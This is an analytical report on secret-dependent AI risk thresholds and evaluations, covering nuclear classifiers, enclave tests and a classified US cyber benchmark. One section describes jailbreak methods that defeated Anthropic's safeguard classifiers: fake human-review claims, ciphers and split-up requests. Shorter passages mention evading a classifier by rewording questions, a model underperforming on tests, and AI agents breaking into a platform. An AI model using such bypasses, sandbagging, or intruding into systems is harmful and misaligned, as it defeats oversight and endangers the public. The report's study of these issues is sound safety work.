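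When a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Since the move, nuclear risk has had no such threshold. OpenAI lists strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government as a possible response, but it does not say what test result would prompt this. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

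OpenAI is right that a company cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, but it sets other thresholds on partial evidence, such as using biological tests as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. A rough nuclear threshold based on specialists' judgement, as with o1, seems no less defensible. The secrecy argument is even weaker for radiological weapons, because they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and secrets about bomb design have little bearing on them. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work informs its radiological work and that it puts nuclear weapons first because they could do more harm.

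OpenAI left the gap in place when it wrote its governance framework for Californian and European law in May 2026, and repeated its explanation almost word for word. The framework has three tiers for CBRN risk, and the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI can cite these tiers to meet the EU's Code of Practice, but they would not show that a model had become dangerous in nuclear matters. The company has promised to revise its main framework, but its *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

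Anthropic has dropped its nuclear thresholds too. The policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4, which METR quotes, still covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Secrecy may have made the change easier, but it was probably not the only cause at either company, since both also cite attackers' lack of material.

### Thresholds based on capability alone

A developer that cannot estimate the added risk can base its threshold on what the model can do. The EU's Code of Practice allows this, since it requires companies to define their tiers by capability but makes estimates of risk optional. OpenAI, for example, decides in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs those scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

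This is practical because the developer can do all of it without seeing secret information. But whoever chooses the score still has to guess the baseline. In the invented example, helping 30% of people produce a sound plan adds little risk if the site's defences are strong and a good deal if they are weak. A threshold based only on planning would be the same in both cases.

Capability thresholds work better for novel weapons. Without the model, a team would need one of the few hundred specialists Anthropic has in mind, so *p*₀ is close to zero. If a model raised the chance of success to 5%, it would hardly matter whether the baseline had been 0.01% or 0.1%, since the increase would be about five percentage points either way. OpenAI's "Critical" level likewise concerns new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent". Theft and sabotage are much older problems, and a developer cannot safely ignore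 the baseline for them because the chance of success depends heavily on existing defences.

### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having shown that the model needed them. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain CBRN weapons. In the statement that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under this approach, the company treats a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it.

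That suits a secret baseline quite well. If the developer in the invented example knows only that the baseline is between 0.1% and 4%, the model adds between 0.001 and 0.04 successes a year. The upper figure exceeds one per century, so the developer strengthens its safeguards. It then has a reason to seek better information, which might allow it to relax them later.

OpenAI took the same approach in August 2026, when it could not rule out the "Critical" cyber level for Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Monitoring across the company's research used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models did. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard.

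Not all of this was due to precaution, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the "Critical" level, 25 days after first deciding that it might be. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have been under weaker controls during those 25 days.

More tests could settle the question about Astra, but a developer worried about sabotage of a nuclear plant has no comparable test, so its provisional safeguards might become permanent. That would be acceptable if they only blocked questions about the security of particular sites, but harder to justify if they also interfered with ordinary nuclear engineering. A company also has to define a threshold before it can take precautions on the grounds that a model might have reached it, and OpenAI has never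 defined one for nuclear risk.

The approach also becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually a company can rule out very little. In February 2026 Anthropic described this difficulty with a different threshold, for models that automate AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk.

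Later that month Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety instead of placing each model at a fixed safety level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

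For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This claim is about *p*₁ − *p*₀, so the missing baseline is still a problem. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Thresholds set by governments

A government could combine intelligence about attempts with operators' evidence about defences, and tell developers only the resulting limit. In the invented example, with two attempts a year, it might accept 0.01 extra successes a year. If the baseline were 0.1%, a model could multiply the success rate by up to six, since 2 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.01. If the baseline were 4%, a model could raise it by only an eighth, since 2 × 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.01. The developer could compare its test result with that limit without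 seeing the baseline.

The threshold would reveal something about the baseline. Anyone who knew how much risk the government accepted could infer a high rate of successful attacks from a strict threshold, which would suggest weak defences or frequent attempts. Officials could disguise this by rounding the threshold, adding a safety margin or using one threshold for several kinds of attack, but this would make it less accurate. They could also keep the threshold secret, as the United States has done for cyber capability.

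So far, the main laws in California and the European Union let developers choose their own thresholds. GovAI notes that these laws built on the companies' voluntary policies. Governments therefore rely on thresholds set by companies that don't have access to the governments' intelligence.

The Californian law may also reward vague wording. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would have an easier case against a company that defined "significantly" as a 50% increase than against one that left the word undefined.

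Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all frontier developers, decide which of them must make a case for safety, and judge whether the case is good enough. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence. Anthropic would benefit from such a system because it would also bind its competitors, but that does not make the proposal wrong. A larger problem is that outsiders could not check a limit that officials derived from secret evidence. A legislature could reduce this problem by debating and setting the acceptable risk in public, and leaving only the calculation to people with security clearances. Citizens would then know how much risk their government had accepted, though they would still have to trust the officials' calculation.

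## How can a model be tested against secrets its developer may not see?

A government that will not hand its secrets to a developer can still use them to test the developer's model. Its specialists can question the model on a secure network and report back. Or the two sides can use encryption to run a test whose questions or answers the developer never sees. The US government has tested Anthropic's models on a secure network since 2024, but encrypted tests have so far worked only in small trials without classified material. In both cases, the developer needs to know what went wrong to fix it, and the government may want to keep that information secret.

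### Claude on a classified network

NNSA experts began top secret tests of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

Testing on a classified network avoids most of the legal obstacles to a realistic test. The testers can put classified details into their questions, and they know enough to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. If the model produces Restricted Data, the transcript is already on a secure system, where people who work with such secrets can read it and Anthropic's uncleared staff don't have to.

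Axios reported in November 2024 that the pilot would run until February 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had already released that model in June, so the tests could improve its safeguards but not affect the original release. In October, President Biden had called for the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were too sensitive, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that wanted to do their own testing. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how hard the questions were or how well either model answered them.

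Outside readers can judge Anthropic's chemical tests much better than its nuclear ones. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic's system card describes a trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It also lists the model's weaknesses, including arithmetic errors and over-optimistic plans. The card's summary of risk findings has no nuclear entry.

### A list the company could read

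In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA had given it a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff use it, which in practice means it was controlled but not classified. This let the government tell the company what to look for without explaining all the reasons.

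Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Checking the classifier was difficult because neither side could share its best examples. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated many more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the labels it expected. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 invented prompts.

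Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. This is much easier than putting every company's models on a classified network. But each company that receives the list adds to the risk of a leak, and someone who had read it could word their questions to avoid the indicators.

The list also leaves Anthropic's engineers dependent on the NNSA. If users start asking about a subject that is not on the list, engineers who do not know why the existing indicators matter cannot easily tell whether it is just as dangerous. The NNSA would have to keep revising the list as models and users change.

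### What 300 prompts can show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations flagged by mistake, but later corrected this to harmful ones that the classifier had missed.

Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of harmless prompts, but the percentages imply it. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *s* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

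0.052 × *s* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives *s* ≈ 0.73

About 27% of the prompts were therefore harmless. If the total was a little over 300, that makes roughly 85.

A classifier can get 85 harmless prompts right and still wrongly flag many others in ordinary use. If it wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless prompts, its chance of getting 85 in a row right is 0.965⁸⁵, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on the test therefore rules out false-alarm rates above about 3.5%, but not lower ones.

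That leaves a wide range, because people with harmless questions about nuclear subjects probably far outnumber those trying to build a weapon. The table shows what would happen if users had 100,000 harmless conversations on these subjects and 10 harmful ones. The conversation counts are invented, but all three false-alarm rates are compatible with the published test.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
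|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3,500 | 9 or 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 or 10 | About half |

To show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, ten times as many prompts as in the whole set. The overall accuracy of 96.2% is an even weaker guide to performance on real traffic, because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

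The detection rate is more reliable, because Anthropic tested roughly 230 harmful prompts. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be between about 91% and 97%. But Axios reports that Anthropic used the invented prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If it used the same prompts for both, the classifier would do less well on new material.

These calculations also treat the invented prompts as a random sample of real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts were clearer than real conversations. When it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as being about the news.

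Anthropic has not said how often the classifier raises false alarms. Even a few thousand might be manageable if a quick second check removes most of them. They would matter more if the classifier blocked answers directly, since engineering students and journalists would lose access to ordinary information.

The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the invented set because nobody had written these prompts to suit the classifier. Anthropic does not say how many of these prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any.

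### Can a model reveal secrets it never learned?

In the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to Anthropic's work. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. As the institute summarizes the argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier that guards against revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater".

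The red-teaming results warrant caution because a model that gets a classified detail wrong when NNSA experts ask for it may never have seen that detail. The failure would not show that the experts had asked the right questions or that the safeguards worked. It would also be weak evidence about a later model with different training data or better reasoning.

The objection is weaker if it means that a model cannot produce secret information without secret training data. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The Livermore physicists had also made substantial progress without secret documents. These cases make it plausible that a language model could do the same, though they do not prove it.

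Khlaaf's argument also doesn't show that the classifier, which examines conversations for signs of weapons development, is useless. Someone who wants to build a weapon may ask questions that reveal this intent even if Claude can't answer them. Identifying that person could help the company and perhaps the police, though that benefit is different from keeping nuclear secrets out of Claude's answers.

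Anthropic justifies the work mainly by arguing that as models become more capable, developers need to monitor closely whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It is sensible to build a safeguard before it is needed, especially when the first attempt may have faults. But this argument would support the classifier whatever the NNSA had found, so it isn't evidence that Claude was dangerous when Anthropic introduced the classifier. The NNSA also based its indicators on tests of earlier models, and a more capable model might help in ways those tests did not reveal.

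The NNSA could largely settle the matter by publishing how often Claude correctly answered questions whose answers are classified. A high rate would refute Khlaaf, but potential attackers would also learn from it that the model might be useful to them. Even a low rate might be sensitive if the agency published one for each new model, because people could see with which release the rate rose.

### Flaws that engineers could fix

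Anthropic has learned much more from government testers when they tested its own safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about a year of work with UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US Commerce Department's AI testing body was then called. The testers tried to defeat Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which are meant to detect and stop jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules).

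Anthropic gave the testers unusually good access. They could use prerelease versions of the safeguards and compare models with full protection, partial protection and none. They saw how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses the company already knew about, and which specific requests it prohibited. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether changing an attack had brought it closer to success. At critical times, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

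The testers found that they could bypass the early classifiers entirely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic fixed this. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into pieces that looked harmless separately, and Anthropic improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different requests, led the company to redesign the safeguards because a narrow fix would have left related weaknesses in place.

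This is Anthropic's own account, and it omits the number of flaws and any measure of how much harder the safeguards became to defeat. Shortly before Anthropic published it in September 2025, the testers' automated system had produced another effective universal jailbreak. The account is still far more informative than anything Anthropic has published about the NNSA's tests, because it describes the kinds of flaws found and how the company responded.

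The main reason for the difference is probably who owned the secrets. Anthropic could choose to show the testers how its safeguards worked, and the testers could report a flaw without explaining how to make a weapon. They could describe a trick for getting dangerous biology questions past a filter, using a harmless question as the example. The NNSA cannot so easily explain why an answer about weapon design is dangerous, because the explanation may be as sensitive as the answer.

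The work could therefore be divided between cleared specialists, who would decide what a nuclear classifier should look for, and people without clearances, who would try to get round it with disguised but harmless prompts. The testers could start with the ciphers and broken-up requests that defeated Anthropic's other classifiers. Anthropic's invented prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless conversations, so they cannot show how well the nuclear classifier would handle these tactics.

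### Secure enclaves

If a government tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer's computers receive every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to store or read the questions, but the government has to trust that promise. If the developer hands over the model instead, it has to trust the government with its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

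A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep its contents hidden even from the company that owns the machine. Enclaves rely partly on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to run a test together:

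1. The developer or the evaluator rents a suitable computer from a cloud company. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other special control over it.
2. The processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company's staff cannot read the contents even if they physically inspect the memory.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Each side checks that the hash matches the software it expects.
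4. Each side examines the program the other wants to run. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, as long as those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The test starts only when both have approved it.
6. The enclave sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops software for such tests, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the participants used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computers ran for 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving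 the test.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a company's private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content.

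OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the responses. The method would suit tests of a model on nuclear topics well, since cleared specialists could mark dangerous answers without showing them to the developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that it could be particularly useful for sensitive tests by government bodies.

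But the Gemini test depended heavily on Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. AVERI also could not inspect everything, because some of the code was proprietary to Google and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a government might not if the questions concerned nuclear weapons.

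Even a better arrangement assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer will not work together to break the protection, and that the software has no serious faults. The security company Trail of Bits checked an enclave system that WhatsApp had built for private AI processing and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after it had calculated the hash of its software. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the hash.

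Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a fairly small model, and the test ran on a single graphics processor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concluded that the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it would be practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues put an enclave's computing overhead below 5% and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. These views are compatible, because a large model would need many processors working together, and nobody in these pilots had tried that. The timing of messages between the processors might also reveal something about the model.

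Encryption does not change a secret's legal status, so an agency would still need official approval before putting classified questions into a commercial enclave. CAISI has started looking into the method. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a joint research project on evaluations in which models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential for reasons that include national security.

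A working enclave would also give the developer little information for fixing its model. If Google learned only that Gemini had failed 12 of 100 secret questions, it would know there was a problem but not which answers to prevent. The evaluator could add a general description, as the NNSA did with its list of indicators, but more detail would make it easier for Google to work out the questions. Repeated tests could also help Google work them out, because it could change one thing at a time and see whether the score changed.

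### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test without its answers. It works much like a password check on a website, which can store a hash of the password instead of the password itself, then hash whatever the user types and see whether the two hashes match. In a "hashmark", the correct answer takes the place of the password.

Experts write questions and hash their answers. They compute each hash from both the question and the answer, so that nobody can prepare one table of hashes for the whole test. They send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who passes the questions to the other experts. Those experts answer the questions they can and return hashes of their answers. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or for which their hashes differ. The rest go into the published test, and the auditor never sees the correct answers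 in readable form.

A developer can then ask its model the questions, hash the model's answers and count the matches. It needs no enclave, security clearance or meeting with the experts, and doesn't have to show its model to anyone. If the model gets an answer wrong, the developer learns only that it was wrong.

A hashmark works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. If an expert and a model give the same answer in slightly different words, the hashes of the two answers will not match. A hashmark therefore cannot test whether a model can write a workable plan or explain why an experiment failed.

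It also works badly if people can guess the answer, because anyone can hash a list of likely answers and look for a match. Bricman suggests using a deliberately slow calculation, for instance one that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. For a question with 1,000 plausible answers, an attacker would need at most about 17 hours with one core, or ten minutes with 100 cores. A language model could shorten this further by putting the most likely answers first. If the correct answer were among its first ten guesses, the attacker would find it within ten minutes on a single core.

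A match also confirms that the guess is right. The Energy Department's "no comment" policy was meant to prevent this kind of confirmation about nuclear weapons. Someone with several possible figures from public sources could use the published hashes to find out which one the experts had chosen. This would be more useful to people who already knew a good deal, who are among those the government has most reason to worry about.

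The questions stay readable, so anyone can see what the experts consider important. Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many less important ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by answering only those correctly. The experts could report separate scores only if they revealed which questions were sensitive.

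The developer also marks its own test, so it could claim a low score to make a model look safe or a high one to impress customers. Nobody else could check the score without access to the model. Bricman hopes cryptography will eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular model on the right questions and reported the result correctly. Even with such a proof, the score could understate the model's ability, because a model can give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly.

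## What happens when the government's own test and threshold are secret?

Cybersecurity is the field where developers can test their models most realistically without secret information, and until 2026 they chose their own thresholds for it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and use it to set a threshold. Developers may now have to plan a release around a limit they cannot see. The administration has also kept the rules for taking part private, though the order did not require this.

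### The text of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (full text in Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to carry out two tasks. The NSA is the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

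The order's first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define.

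The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer.

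The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the NNSA's classified nuclear tests are separate. The government has therefore set its secret threshold for the danger that developers could already measure best.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The order sets out how the government will choose which models to examine, but not the standard they must meet. Section 3 gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find, because one clause states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence. Another clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that disagrees with a designation cannot use the order to demand the evidence for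 it.

### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used an export control letter to make Anthropic switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It did not use the benchmark or the framework, neither of which was due until August.

According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the dispute began when Amazon, Anthropic's partner and investor, told the administration that it had found a way to jailbreak the models. The government then ran its own tests. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to announce the letter. Amodei read it and realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline. When he called back that night, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

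Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Agency heads gradually approved the rest, and both models returned on 1 July.

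Much of this account comes from one unnamed US official, and Anthropic might tell it differently. Neither CAISI nor the NSA published the tests or explained what result would have been good enough. Cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, nobody outside the talks can tell whether officials held Anthropic to a standard they did not apply to its competitors or had evidence that the experts lacked.

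Anthropic at least learned a good deal from the talks. Its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists, which is far more useful to an engineer than a verdict. OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with the government about its own GPT-5.6, but it could not see what officials had told Anthropic.

OpenAI had already begun a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the administration's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, saying it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July.

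The White House maintains that it does not approve releases. An official told CNBC this in July, in a story reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be legally correct, because OpenAI could have refused a request. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The center is a progressive think tank that firmly opposes the administration, but readers who don't share its politics can still easily understand OpenAI's caution.

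### A framework for invited companies

Before the order, CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency, so CAISI and its superiors decided whether to publish anything.

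Administration officials then directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order also gave the NSA the decision about covered models, and it doesn't require the NSA director to consult anyone from the Commerce Department. CAISI kept testing, as the Anthropic dispute shows, but it had less authority and less of its work was public.

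The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Axios describes the benchmark and threshold as classified under the order, but the order does not designate the framework as classified. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

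On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. It is unclear how much even the large companies knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they arrived at the meeting without having seen the details.

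A company needs to know the framework's details before it can sensibly volunteer, because the framework is supposed to set out how the government will protect a model from theft, guard against dishonest insiders and handle trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that a participating company may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that hackers may want to steal this information once it is on federal systems. A developer that was not invited has to weigh these risks without knowing the framework's terms.

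Some developers may not need to take part. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, small open-source companies were harmed less by being left out than it seems, but they cannot check whether a particular model qualifies without the text.

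Efforts to obtain the framework have failed so far. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration the same month. In a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the administration nevertheless declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The order classifies the benchmark, which would explain a refusal to release it, but contains no such reason for withholding the framework.

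| Part of the system | What the public knows | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | It measures advanced cyber capabilities | The agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold | The NSA director has a say in it or sets it alone | The agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Designations | No official list | The developer of the model |
| Framework | Its purposes and the 30-day limit | The companies that officials briefed |
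| Choice of trusted partners | No published criteria | The agencies and participating developers |
| Standard for ending a review | None in the order | Developers that have been through one |

### British testers and rejected models

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

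That reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. If American agencies get the model first, they can repair their systems before anyone else can use it, and each additional tester is another place someone might steal it from. But Britain depends on much of the same software, and the delay does not help its hospitals.

The delay also affects people who never see a classified result. UK AISI publishes some of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them, while US officials reportedly stopped CAISI from doing so. If British testers receive a model only days before its release, they may find a problem too late for the developer to fix it. The institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so the request did not end its access altogether. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered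 whether the framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments.

On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) made a larger claim. It reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of it.

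The article does not identify the models or give the dates or reasons. The "several" models might just be Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the claim adds little. If the administration has also rejected models that the public has never heard of, it has been doing something very close to licensing, which Section 3 does not authorise. A developer could agree to this quietly, because a public dispute would reveal that officials considered its model dangerous.

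### When the developer makes the discovery

In most of the cases so far, the government had a secret that the company wanted to know. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discovered something the government wanted them to keep quiet.

Anthropic had freely published similar work in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk.

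Later discoveries did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

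The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to the summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but attributed it to the Trump administration and could not establish whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies do not mention a request in their statement, but they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing down.

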